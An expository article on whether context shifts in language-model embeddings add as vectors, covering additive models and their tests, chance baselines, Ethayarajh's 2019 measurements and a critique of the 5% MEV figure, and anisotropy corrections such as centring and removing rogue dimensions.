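# Linear compositionality of contextual embeddings: whether the effects of context add and subtract as vectors

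## What it means for context to add as a vector

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, which changes with the surrounding text. Linear compositionality of contextual embeddings is the hypothesis that a given context changes the vector by roughly the same amount in roughly the same direction, whatever the word is. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could measure the change on a few words, then add it to the vectors of other words, subtract it again, or combine it with the change that a second context makes.

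### Vectors in and out of context

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors, so information from neighbouring tokens enters step by step. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) writes this as a repeated mapping from T vectors, one per token, to T new ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or contextual embedding. BERT-type models use the text on both sides of a token, while GPT-type models use only the text before it.

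Older methods stop at the lookup. Word2vec (2013) has one vector per word and no layers that could alter it, so its vectors are static embeddings. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) explains the difference with the word "bank". Its word2vec vector is the same in "bank account" and "bank of the river", while BERT computes a vector for it from the rest of the sentence. Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* gives toy numbers for the example. The static vector begins (0.3, 0.2, −0.8). The contextual vector begins (0.9, −0.2, 1.6) in "open a bank account" and (−1.9, −0.4, 0.1) in "on the river bank". Subtracting the river vector from the account vector gives a context shift that begins (2.8, 0.2, 1.5), with the river phrase as the reference.

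Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. On the three coordinates above, the two "bank" vectors have a cosine of about −0.41. Real hidden states rarely differ this much, partly because of anisotropy, an uneven spread of directions. Ethayarajh (2019) measured it in three early models in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* and found that even the vectors of unrelated words tend to point in similar directions.

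The idea that a difference in meaning could be a fixed vector is older than transformers. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace it to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who in 1973 placed animal words as points in a space and solved analogies by completing a parallelogram. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found the same pattern in word vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, though nobody had trained the network for this. The vector from "apple" to "apples" was close to the vector from "car" to "cars", and king − man + woman was very close to queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what?), the method got almost 40% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

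Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, then designed word2vec to preserve such regularities. However, their scoring discards the question's own words before searching for the nearest vector, so it can never return "king" as the answer. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test flawed but still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors.

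### The additive model and its test

Those experiments compared different words. With contextual embeddings the word can stay the same while the text around it changes, and it is much less obvious that anything should add. As Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, point out, all the tokens of a text affect its embedding jointly, so there may be no simple relationship between the whole and its words. The additive model is the guess that there is one anyway:

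h(word, context) = mean + word vector + context vector

The mean is the same for every word and context. The word vector depends only on the word, and the context vector only on the context. "Word" and "context" can stand for any two factors. Song and Zhong use a token's position and the text it sits in. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use the current token and the task the model has to infer, such as which of several biased dice produced a sequence of rolls. They present the additive form as a property to check on small transformers, and it holds only if the interaction between task and token becomes negligible as the text gets longer. In one of their synthetic languages, where bracket strings are hidden among random tokens, the additive form does not apply because hidden states do not settle into a function of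 task and token.

The word and context vectors in the sum are not unique, because adding some vector to every word vector and subtracting it from every context vector leaves every total unchanged. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the word vectors to sum to zero and the context vectors to do the same. Averaging then gives the best-fitting vectors. A word's vector, for example, is the average of its hidden states over all contexts, minus the overall mean. This is a balanced two-way analysis of variance, and it appears as an exercise in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024).

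The smallest grid on which the model can fail has two words and two contexts. Take "bank" and "branch", each at the end of "To fish in the river, we went to the ..." and of "To open an account, we went to the ...". Let the first index stand for the word and the second for the context:

- h00: "bank" in the river sentence
- h10: "branch" in the river sentence
- h01: "bank" in the account sentence
- h11: "branch" in the account sentence

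The context shift for "bank" is h01 − h00. Put the additive model in, and the mean and the word vector drop out, leaving the account vector minus the river vector. The shift for "branch", h11 − h10, leaves exactly the same thing. So the two shifts must be equal, and their difference must vanish:

h11 − h10 − h01 + h00 = 0

Trager and colleagues prove that, for any number of factors, a set of vectors is decomposable if and only if the difference between two of them never depends on the components they share. On a larger grid of words and contexts, the vectors are therefore decomposable exactly when the double difference is zero for every choice of two words and two contexts.

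Suppose h00 = (1, 0), h10 = (3, 1) and h01 = (2, 2). The additive model predicts h11 = h10 + h01 − h00 = (4, 3). If the actual vector is (4, 5), the interaction residual, measured against the other three cells, is the double difference (0, 2). The shift for "bank" is (1, 2) and the shift for "branch" is (1, 4). The second shift is almost twice as long as the first, and the residual is nearly as long as the "bank" shift. The cosine between the shifts is still 0.98 because cosine ignores length, whereas additivity requires the shifts to match in both length and direction.

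A vector common to all four cells has no effect on the test, because it is added twice and subtracted twice. Adding (10, 10) to every cell of the example leaves the double difference at (0, 2) but raises the cosine between the two "bank" vectors from 0.71 to 0.999. So anisotropy that consists of one large shared vector can badly distort a comparison of raw hidden states without changing the double difference. Any component that depends only on the word or only on the context also cancels.

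### How well an additive fit does by chance

Real double differences are never exactly zero, so researchers need a way to judge whether they are close enough. A common measure is the share of variance that the word and context vectors account for, where the total is the sum of the squared distances of all vectors from the overall mean. In the example, the word and context vectors account for 18 out of a total of 19, or about 95%.

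That figure sounds better than it is. Fill a grid of n words and m contexts with unrelated random vectors, fit the additive model anyway, and it will still capture a good part of the variance, because the fitting procedure chooses the word and context vectors to suit the data. How much follows from counting. Once the mean is gone, the nm cells have nm − 1 independent directions in which to vary. The word vectors sum to zero, so they cover n − 1 of these directions, and the context vectors cover m − 1. Random variation spreads evenly over all the directions on average, so the additive model captures

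(n + m − 2) / (nm − 1)

of it. For a two-by-two grid that is two thirds. For ten by ten it is 18 out of 99, or 18%.

*Linear Model and Extensions* derives the same average differently. When the predictors have no effect and the noise is normal, the share of variance that a regression explains follows a Beta distribution, whose mean is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of observations. This average does not depend on normal noise. If we shuffle any fixed set of vectors among the cells and refit the regression for every possible shuffle, the mean share is exactly the same fraction. The fraction is therefore also the expected value of a permuted baseline, the score a test gives after its labels are shuffled. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) describes the full procedure, which refits the regression for every shuffle and so gives the spread of chance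 scores as well as their average.

Chance scores vary most for short vectors. With two coordinates, as in the example, about one random two-by-two grid in ten scores at least 95%. With 768 independent coordinates, the width of the smaller BERT model, a random grid nearly always scores within four points of 67%. Hidden states vary unevenly across their coordinates, so their chance scores should vary more than that.

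A high share can also be misleading when contexts have little effect, and this chance level does not correct for that. The word vectors alone would then account for almost all the variance, so the additive model would score close to 100% even if every word shifted in its own direction. It is safer to subtract each word's average first, then measure how much of the remaining variation the shared context vectors capture. Shuffling the contexts separately within each word gives a chance level of 1/n for this stricter score. The example scores 10/11, against a chance level of 1/2.

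| Words × contexts | Chance share, all variation | Chance share, variation within words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 × 50 | 51% | 50% |
| 50 × 2 | 51% | 2% |
| 10 × 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 × 100 | 2% | 1% |

Comparing many words with and without some change is a natural design, as in the row with 50 words and two contexts. An additive fit to such a grid captures half of the variance even when the data are pure noise.

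### Fitting, predicting and changing the output

"Context adds as a vector" can mean that an additive model fits the vectors already observed. It can also mean that the additive model predicts the vector of a combination nobody has measured, or that adding the vector inside a running language model changes the output in the expected way. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

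Fitting the additive model to all four cells of the example by averaging leaves an error of (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5) in each cell. Predicting the fourth cell from the other three gives an error of (0, 2), four times as large. According to *Linear Model and Extensions*, the error on a left-out observation equals its ordinary residual divided by one minus its leverage, which measures how strongly an observation influences its own fitted value. Every cell of a two-by-two grid has a leverage of 3/4, so the error grows by a factor of four. On a ten-by-ten grid the factor is only 1.23, so a good fit there is some evidence that the model will predict unseen combinations well.

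*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) tests for both. It fits one vector per attribute, then leaves out one entity at a time and predicts that entity's embedding from its attributes. It checks, among other things, whether the true embedding is the prediction's nearest neighbour, and compares the scores with those from shuffled pairings. The test still covers only new combinations of known attributes. To add the shift to a word outside the grid, a researcher first needs that word's vector in at least one context.

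Fitting a sum to one layer can't show whether the sum matters to the model, because that depends on what later layers do with it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, show how much the structure of a hidden state can differ from what the model uses. Their prompts state that an event runs from one month to another, such as January to March, and that this is as long as the time from a third month, such as May, to a month the model must supply. They varied the three given months independently and split the last token's hidden state exactly into a mean, one vector for each given month, and interaction terms for each pair of months and for all three. They then removed one interaction term at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. With nothing removed, the model had the right month among its top three guesses for 85% of prompts.

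The interaction between the second and third months had a very regular geometry, organised by the difference between them, but removing it barely changed the accuracy. The interaction between the first and second months was similarly regular, and removing it around layers 15 to 17 cut the accuracy sharply. The geometry of the two terms did not show which one the model was using.

The same experiment also shows a limit of the additive model. The gap between the first two months cannot appear in the single-month vectors because it depends on both months, and the answer depends on all three. From about layer 18, Arora and colleagues got better accuracy by keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction, and discarding every additive term, than by using the untouched hidden state. On a task like this, treating the interaction as noise would discard the information needed for the answer.

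## Ethayarajh's 2019 measurements of how far context changes a word's vector

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector changes when the surrounding text changes. Measuring this is simpler than determining whether context adds as a vector, which depends on how the effects of context compare from word to word. The study covered BERT-base and GPT-2, which are transformers with 12 layers each, and ELMo, an older model. ELMo builds a static vector from each word's characters, then feeds these vectors to a two-layer recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

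The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, contests in which programs rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The same words recur in different sentences. For example, "dog" occurs in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts and estimated the measures and their baselines from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

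### Three measures and their baselines

Self-similarity is the average cosine between one word's vectors in different contexts. For a word with vectors x₁, ..., xₙ in a given layer:

SelfSim = (1 / (n² − n)) × Σ cos(xⱼ, xₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

It equals 1 if the vectors all point the same way, and it falls as context changes their direction.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. Here x₁, ..., xₙ are the vectors of the sentence's n words, and s is their average:

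IntraSim = (1 / n) × Σ cos(xᵢ, s)

If intra-sentence similarity is high while self-similarity is low, context moves the vectors of all the words in a sentence towards one point. If both are low, each word's vector changes with context but stays distinct from those of the other words in the sentence.

Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is meant to show how well one static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. Put the vectors in a matrix, one per row. The squares of the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂, ... divide the total squared length of the vectors among perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the most that any single direction can capture. The measure is the share that this direction gets:

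MEV = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + ...)

Ethayarajh calls this best direction the first principal component and treats it as the best possible static vector for the word.

Anisotropy makes all three scores hard to interpret. Ethayarajh measured it as the average cosine between randomly sampled word occurrences, which is 0 for isotropic vectors (spread evenly over all directions) and close to 1 for vectors packed into a narrow cone. For vectors of length one, this average equals the squared length of their mean, so it detects only unevenness that shifts the mean away from zero. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring the data therefore brings it to about zero however the points are distributed. Vectors that all lie on one line, half pointing each way, also have an average cosine of zero.

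Ethayarajh subtracted this random-word cosine from self-similarity and from intra-sentence similarity, separately for each layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has vectors that are less alike than those of unrelated words. The baseline for MEV is the share of variance that the first principal component captures in a random sample of word occurrences.

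### More context-specific vectors in higher layers

The vectors were anisotropic in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, the cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy generally increased with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Newer models are also anisotropic, though the pattern across layers varies. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of 0.74 to 0.94 between random pairs in the least anisotropic layers of three code models. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites work in which anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of GPT-type models.

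Average self-similarity, minus the baseline, fell with depth in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, whose last-layer vectors were almost as context-specific as the adjusted measure allows.

Stopwords, the common words that mostly serve a grammatical function, had some of the most context-specific vectors. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the lowest self-similarity. These words have few distinct senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its number of meanings does, and that the models do not just pick from a short list of sense vectors. Consistent with this, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) found in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* that the vectors of "once" in BERT's sixth layer had a variance of 254, against 81 for "winked", though the two words' vectors had nearly the same average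 squared length.

The fall in self-similarity may depend on how much the contexts differ in meaning. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, compared matching words in pairs of phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "where did they come from ?" and "where are they from ?". BERT's later layers gave these words more similar vectors than its earlier layers did. Rising anisotropy alone could produce that pattern in unadjusted cosines, so the two results may conflict less than they seem. Burdick and colleagues also found that a word's two vectors in BERT's last layer were less alike the further its position had moved between the phrases (a rank correlation of −0.29 over 2,181 pairs), so some of what counts as context-specificity is not due to meaning.

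The three models differed most on intra-sentence similarity. In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more similar in higher layers. In BERT, they mostly became less similar, but their adjusted score stayed positive, which Ethayarajh took to mean that they were still more similar than the vectors of random words. In GPT-2, the adjusted score was close to zero in most layers.

These scores need care because the baseline compares two words, while IntraSim compares each word with an average that includes the word itself. For vectors of equal length, IntraSim equals the square root of c + (1 − c)/n, where c is the average cosine between two different words of the sentence and n is the number of words. If the words of a ten-word sentence are only as similar as random words, with c = 0.6, IntraSim is 0.8. Subtracting the baseline of 0.6 leaves an adjusted score of 0.2, when it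 should be zero. Such a sentence gets an adjusted score of at least 0.2 for any c between 0 and 0.6.

The adjusted scores for ELMo and BERT were above 0.20 in all but one layer. This effect alone could produce scores of about that size, even if neighbouring words were no more alike than random words. GPT-2's near-zero scores are therefore surprisingly low. Either the words in a sentence were less alike than random words, or a few very long vectors dominated the sentence averages.

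### Static vectors made from contextual ones

Ethayarajh also used the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors as a static embedding for that word, and tested these embeddings on nine standard benchmarks against two older sets of static vectors, GloVe and FastText. The best ones came from BERT's first layer and beat both GloVe and FastText on six of the nine benchmarks. On the Google analogy questions, which use the parallelogram test, they scored 0.236, against 0.189 for GloVe and 0.203 for FastText. Embeddings from BERT's last layer scored 0.184 on the same questions, and those from GPT-2's first layer scored 0.052.

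The analogy scores are based on differences between words after each word's contexts have been collapsed into a single vector, so they are not evidence about context shifts. A simpler method for producing these vectors soon followed. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) reports that Bommasani and colleagues (2020) pooled a word's vectors over many contexts and found that a plain average worked best.

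### The doubtful 5% figure

The study's best-known result is that, on average, a static embedding can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh inferred that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) still cites the figure for BERT as an established finding. Before the baseline adjustment, the average was already below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, but it was around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

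These numbers are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Let M be the squared length of a word's average vector, and let Q be the average squared length of its individual vectors. The direction of the average vector captures at least a share M/Q of the total squared length, and the best direction cannot do worse, so

MEV ≥ M/Q

If a word's n vectors all have the same length, M/Q equals S + (1 − S)/n, where S is the raw self-similarity, so MEV cannot be lower than S. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words already have an average cosine of about 0.6, and Ethayarajh found that a word's own vectors are more alike than those of different words. The raw MEV in those layers should therefore be above 60%, twice the reported value.

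Unequal vector lengths could explain some of the gap in GPT-2. Long vectors count for more in MEV but not in self-similarity, so a word could have a low MEV if it had many short vectors that point in similar directions and several long ones that point in different directions. This explanation does not work for BERT. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured M and Q directly in the sixth layer of BERT-base, and the inequality holds for vectors of any length. For "once", M is 239.9 and Q is 494.1, so the printed formula must give at least 49%, and for "winked" it must give at least 83%. They used uncased BERT and sentences from books, but neither difference seems likely to bring such values below 5%.

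Centring is a more promising explanation. "Variance" and "principal component" normally refer to data from which the mean has been subtracted, here the word's average vector, but Ethayarajh's formula uses the vectors without subtracting it. Ethayarajh also wrote on the Stanford AI Lab blog that a static embedding would explain 100% of the variance if context had no effect. That is true only without centring. If a word's vectors are all identical, centring makes them all zero, and MEV becomes 0/0.

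Centred data can give values close to 5%. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) applied the measure to 24 words from recorded British conversations, using the last layer of BERT-large, and stated that they centred the matrix. MEV was 6% for "duty" and "marriage" and 9% for "planet". The self-similarity of "marriage" was 0.31 even after they subtracted the anisotropy baseline, so its MEV would probably have been several times higher without centring.

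Centring does not fully solve the puzzle either. After centring, n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the first direction captures at least 1/(n − 1) of the variance. For a word with five contexts, the fewest Ethayarajh allowed, this minimum is 25%. A word needs at least 22 contexts to score below 5%, so an average under 5% would require a sample made up mostly of common words. That is possible if Ethayarajh drew occurrences at random, since common words would then turn up more often.

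Ethayarajh probably found the components without centring, a third possibility that the benchmark results suggest. A centred first component is the direction in which a word's vector varies most across contexts, and it would be odd if that direction represented the word's meaning well. An uncentred one should lie close to the average vector. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, found an average cosine of over 0.999 between the two for tokens in BERT's last layer, even when they mixed tokens from unrelated sentences.

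If the software then reported how much of the variance *around the mean* lay along each component, the result could be very low, because a word's vectors may all extend far in the direction of their average but differ mostly in other directions. The 1/(n − 1) minimum would not apply, because the component would no longer be the direction of greatest variance. This is a guess about the calculation. The ACL Anthology, the field's main paper archive, still gives the 5% figure in Ethayarajh's abstract and lists no correction.

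If the percentages do come from centred data, they mean only that context moves a word's vector in many directions rather than mostly along one line. This is a narrower claim than Ethayarajh's, because a static vector might still be an excellent replacement for the word's contextual vectors. Suppose all of a word's vectors lie within 1% of one long vector, and the small differences are spread evenly over 100 directions. The centred MEV is then 1%, but the long vector could replace any of them with almost no error.

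A better method is to pool the vectors of all words and measure how much of their variance lies between the words' averages. One static vector per word can account for this share, and the rest is variance within words. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira made this split for about 12 million token vectors per layer in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and GPT-2. The share within words grew with depth, which supports Ethayarajh's main trend without relying on the MEV figures.

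### Large shifts can still add

Variance within words comes from both the additive model's context vectors and the interaction residual, and Ethayarajh's measures do not separate the two. A word's vector may change a lot because the context adds the same large vector to every word, or because it shifts each word differently.

Two made-up grids show how little self-similarity says about this. Both use "bank" and "branch" in the river and account sentences from before.

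| Grid | Word | River sentence | Account sentence | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts | bank | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 |
| Equal shifts | branch | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) | −0.80 |
| Opposite shifts | bank | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0.995 |
| Opposite shifts | branch | (10, 5) | (10, 4) | 0.997 |

In the first grid, going from the river sentence to the account sentence adds (0, −6) to both words' vectors. The double difference is zero and the additive model fits perfectly, even though each word's two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. In the second grid, context barely turns the vectors, but it adds (0, 1) to "bank" and (0, −1) to "branch", so nothing learned about one word's shift would apply to the other.

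Ethayarajh could not have tested additivity with the SemEval sentences, because they were not written to put different words into the same contexts.

Self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity together come close to testing one additive model, in which each sentence adds a single vector to all of its words. Suppose all vectors have the same length and the word and sentence vectors are unrelated. Then the model implies two increases in cosine over random pairs, one for occurrences of the same word and one for words in the same sentence. These increases must add up to one minus the random-word cosine, which would be about 0.4 in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8. If the sum were well below this, the interaction residual would have to be large.

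GPT-2's low scores on both measures hint at such a shortfall, but intra-sentence similarity is not an average over pairs of words, and GPT-2's vectors may differ too much in length. Using one vector per sentence to represent context is also crude for a model that processes text from left to right, since the first word has none of the sentence's other words as context and the last word has all of them.

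## What subtracting a baseline does to the result

Ethayarajh corrected for anisotropy by subtracting one number per layer from every similarity score. Other researchers change the vectors themselves by centring them, removing the few directions in which the vectors vary most, or rescaling each coordinate. These corrections can produce very different scores from the same data, and only some of them affect a test of additivity.

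### Subtracting a number from the cosine

Suppose every hidden state in a layer is a shared mean m plus a deviation dᵢ, and that all the deviations have length r and are at right angles to m. Each hidden state then has squared length |m|² + r², and the cosine between two of them is

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (|m|² + dᵢ·dⱼ) / (|m|² + r²)

The deviations average to zero, so dᵢ·dⱼ also averages to zero over random pairs. The anisotropy baseline is therefore

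B = |m|² / (|m|² + r²)

Centring removes m and leaves a centred similarity of C = dᵢ·dⱼ / r². In terms of B and C, the raw cosine is B + (1 − B)C. Subtracting the baseline gives

adjusted similarity = (1 − B) × C

So the subtraction removes the mean's contribution but leaves the centred similarity multiplied by 1 − B. Two vectors with a centred similarity of 0.5 get an adjusted score of 0.05 if B is 0.9, and 0.005 if B is 0.99. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − B would restore the 0.5.

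Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so subtracting a baseline B limits the adjusted score to at most 1 − B, whatever the shape of the data. Ethayarajh's baseline for GPT-2's last layer was almost 1, so this ceiling partly explains the near-zero self-similarity there. The ceiling also distorts comparisons between layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured baselines of 0.46 in GPT-2's layer 8 and 0.885 in its last layer. If the centred similarity were 0.5 in both, the adjusted score would fall from 0.27 to 0.06, making the last layer look far more context-specific. Within one layer, the subtraction does no harm because it leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged.

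### Centring and removing the largest components

Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that, for static embeddings, the mean of each set of vectors was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. Subtracting this mean did not make the vectors isotropic, because much of the remaining variance lay in about 10 of the 300 dimensions. A word's coordinates along the top two directions varied visibly with how common the word was.

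Their procedure subtracts the mean, finds the principal components of the centred vectors and removes the first few. They suggest removing about one component per hundred dimensions, and used three for word2vec and two for GloVe. They checked how well cosines matched people's ratings of word similarity on seven datasets. The match improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by up to 5.6 points. On sentence similarity, with each sentence represented by the average of its words' vectors, the score for GloVe rose from 49.2 to 56.8, and the score for word2vec rose by only 0.6 points.

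The printed algorithm has an oddity that matters more for transformers. It computes the components from centred vectors but then subtracts the projections of the *uncentred* ones. With v for a word's vector, μ for the mean and uᵢ for the components, the result is

v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ·v) uᵢ

Along each removed direction uᵢ, every processed vector has the same component, −uᵢ·μ. If the mean μ lies mostly along the top components, the processed vectors therefore keep most of it, with its sign reversed. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same formula to contextual embeddings, where this is a real risk.

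### Rogue dimensions

In transformers, a few coordinates produce most of the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine between two vectors u and v into one contribution per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. One coordinate out of 768 accounted for 88% of the average cosine in BERT's layer 11. Three coordinates accounted for 97% in GPT-2's last layer, and one accounted for 99.6% in XLNet's layer 11. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions and found none in word2vec or GloVe.

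Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer, and the average cosine between random tokens fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four transformers they tested. When they repeated Ethayarajh's self-similarity measurements, words kept a high self-similarity through all the layers, including GPT-2's last, where the earlier results had suggested almost complete context-specificity. Part of this increase is again arithmetic, because subtracting a baseline of at most 0.25 leaves a maximum possible score of at least 0.75.

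Centring removes the influence of a rogue dimension only if its value is nearly constant across tokens. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate had been constant, random tokens would have had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. The measured value was 0.88, so the coordinate must vary widely between tokens. It still dominates after centring, so two tokens look alike if their values for it are on the same side of its mean and opposite if they are not.

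Standardising handles this case by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with centring alone, all-but-the-top and a rank correlation, using human similarity ratings for words. Standardising worked best overall and improved the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most cases but did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. All-but-the-top did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and in GPT-2 no choice of how many components to remove gave a significant improvement. If their code followed the printed formula, the leftover mean could partly explain these poor results.

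These ratings are weak evidence about context shifts, because the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences to get a single vector. Averaging removes most of the effect of context, so a correction that works for word meanings may still erase a context vector.

### What the corrections do to an additive fit

The double difference from the two-by-two grid responds differently to each correction:

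- Subtracting a number from the cosine leaves the vectors alone, so it has no effect.
- Centring all four cells with the same mean also has no effect.
- Removing components deletes whatever part of the double difference lies along them. An exact sum stays exact, but a failure of additivity can disappear.
- Rescaling multiplies each coordinate of the double difference by a constant. It can't create or remove an exact sum.

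Real fits are never exact, however, and rescaling can change how good they look. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100, all of it additive, and another has a variance of 1, all of it interaction. The additive model accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the total variance. After standardising, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and the model accounts for 50%. The raw score weights each coordinate by its variance, so a single rogue dimension can dominate it. The standardised score weights all coordinates equally, including any that are mostly noise. The average chance level is the same for both scores, so a permuted baseline doesn't show which weighting is better.

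### Why a parallelogram keeps the mean

The mean shared by all the embeddings cancels in an offset such as a − b. The parallelogram's prediction, a − b + c, adds two vectors and subtracts one, so it contains the mean once. The true vector d also contains the mean, which raises the cosine between them even if the prediction is otherwise unrelated to d.

How much it raises the cosine follows from the same assumptions as before. If the four deviations are unrelated, the prediction's deviation has a squared length of 3r², and its expected cosine with d is approximately

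B / √(3 − 2B)

| Random-word cosine B | Worthless parallelogram | One unrelated vector | The overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

When the baseline is 0.9, predictions with a cosine of 0.9 to the true vectors are worse than guessing the overall mean every time. After centring, uninformative predictions have an average cosine of about zero, so a positive cosine suggests that the predictions capture something beyond the mean.

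Tests that look for the nearest vector are affected less. When all candidates have the same length, the mean in the prediction adds the same amount to its dot product with each one, so the ranking doesn't change. This fits Mu and Viswanath's results on word analogies, where their full procedure raised accuracy by only 0.5 points for word2vec and 0.3 for GloVe. They suggested that the gain was small because the subtraction in an analogy already cancels the mean and some of the dominant components.

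### Choosing what to subtract

"The baseline" can also be a vector, and researchers have several to choose from.

| Reference vector | What subtracting it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus mean for one layer | What all tokens in that layer share | Common words dominate the average |
| Corpus mean over all layers | What all layers share | Each layer's own offset remains |
| Mean for each position | The average effect of position as well | Typical content of that position goes too |
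| Same word in a neutral prompt | Whatever the two prompts have in common | Differences in length or punctuation count as context |
| Same word with no context | The word's vector on its own | The word may become the first token |

A separate mean for each layer is the safer default because the rogue dimensions differ between layers. Subtracting a mean for each position needs more care because it can create or hide an interaction if "bank" and "branch" stand at different positions. If they stand at the same position in each sentence, the position mean depends only on the context and cancels in the double difference.

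An empty context is a risky baseline in GPT-type models, even though it seems the most natural choice. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2's layers 2 to 11, any two tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, against 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A word with no context is a first token, so subtracting its vector from the word's vector in a sentence adds a component in nearly the same direction to every word's shift. If that component is large, the shifts will look almost parallel whatever the sentence says, and a researcher could easily mistake this effect of position for a shared effect of meaning. Placing the word after neutral text of the same length avoids the problem. The neutral text should also match in punctuation, since some rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops.

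Subtracting the same neutral vector from a word's vectors in two unrelated contexts also makes the two shifts look related, because both include that neutral vector. If all three vectors deviate from the word's average in unrelated directions and by equal amounts, the shifts have an expected cosine of about 0.5. Averaging over k neutral contexts lowers this to 1/(k + 1), or 0.1 for nine contexts.

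The choice of texts also matters for removing components. Mu and Viswanath computed the components from the whole vocabulary. They contrasted this with an earlier method by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2017), which removed the top direction of each dataset's own sentence vectors. That method could remove what the dataset's texts had in common, such as being news. In a test of context shifts, removing components computed from the experiment's own texts may remove the context vector itself.

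### Where anisotropy comes from

An older explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction, so the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argued that this can't be the whole cause. They found substantial anisotropy in models that read and predict characters or bytes, whose vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. Every layer of the speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Among image models, most transformers were anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional networks, an older design without attention, were close to isotropic.

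They looked for the cause in attention, which lets tokens exchange information. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. The products of one token's query with the other tokens' keys become weights that add up to one, and attention is sharp when a few tokens get most of the weight. Adding a large shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper. In BERT models saved at different stages of training, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened.

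Godey and colleagues say that they show a correlation and have not identified the cause. The mechanism also has a gap, because the product of the average query and the average key adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change its attention weights. A large average query can still sharpen attention by magnifying differences between the keys, but a large average key can't do this by itself.

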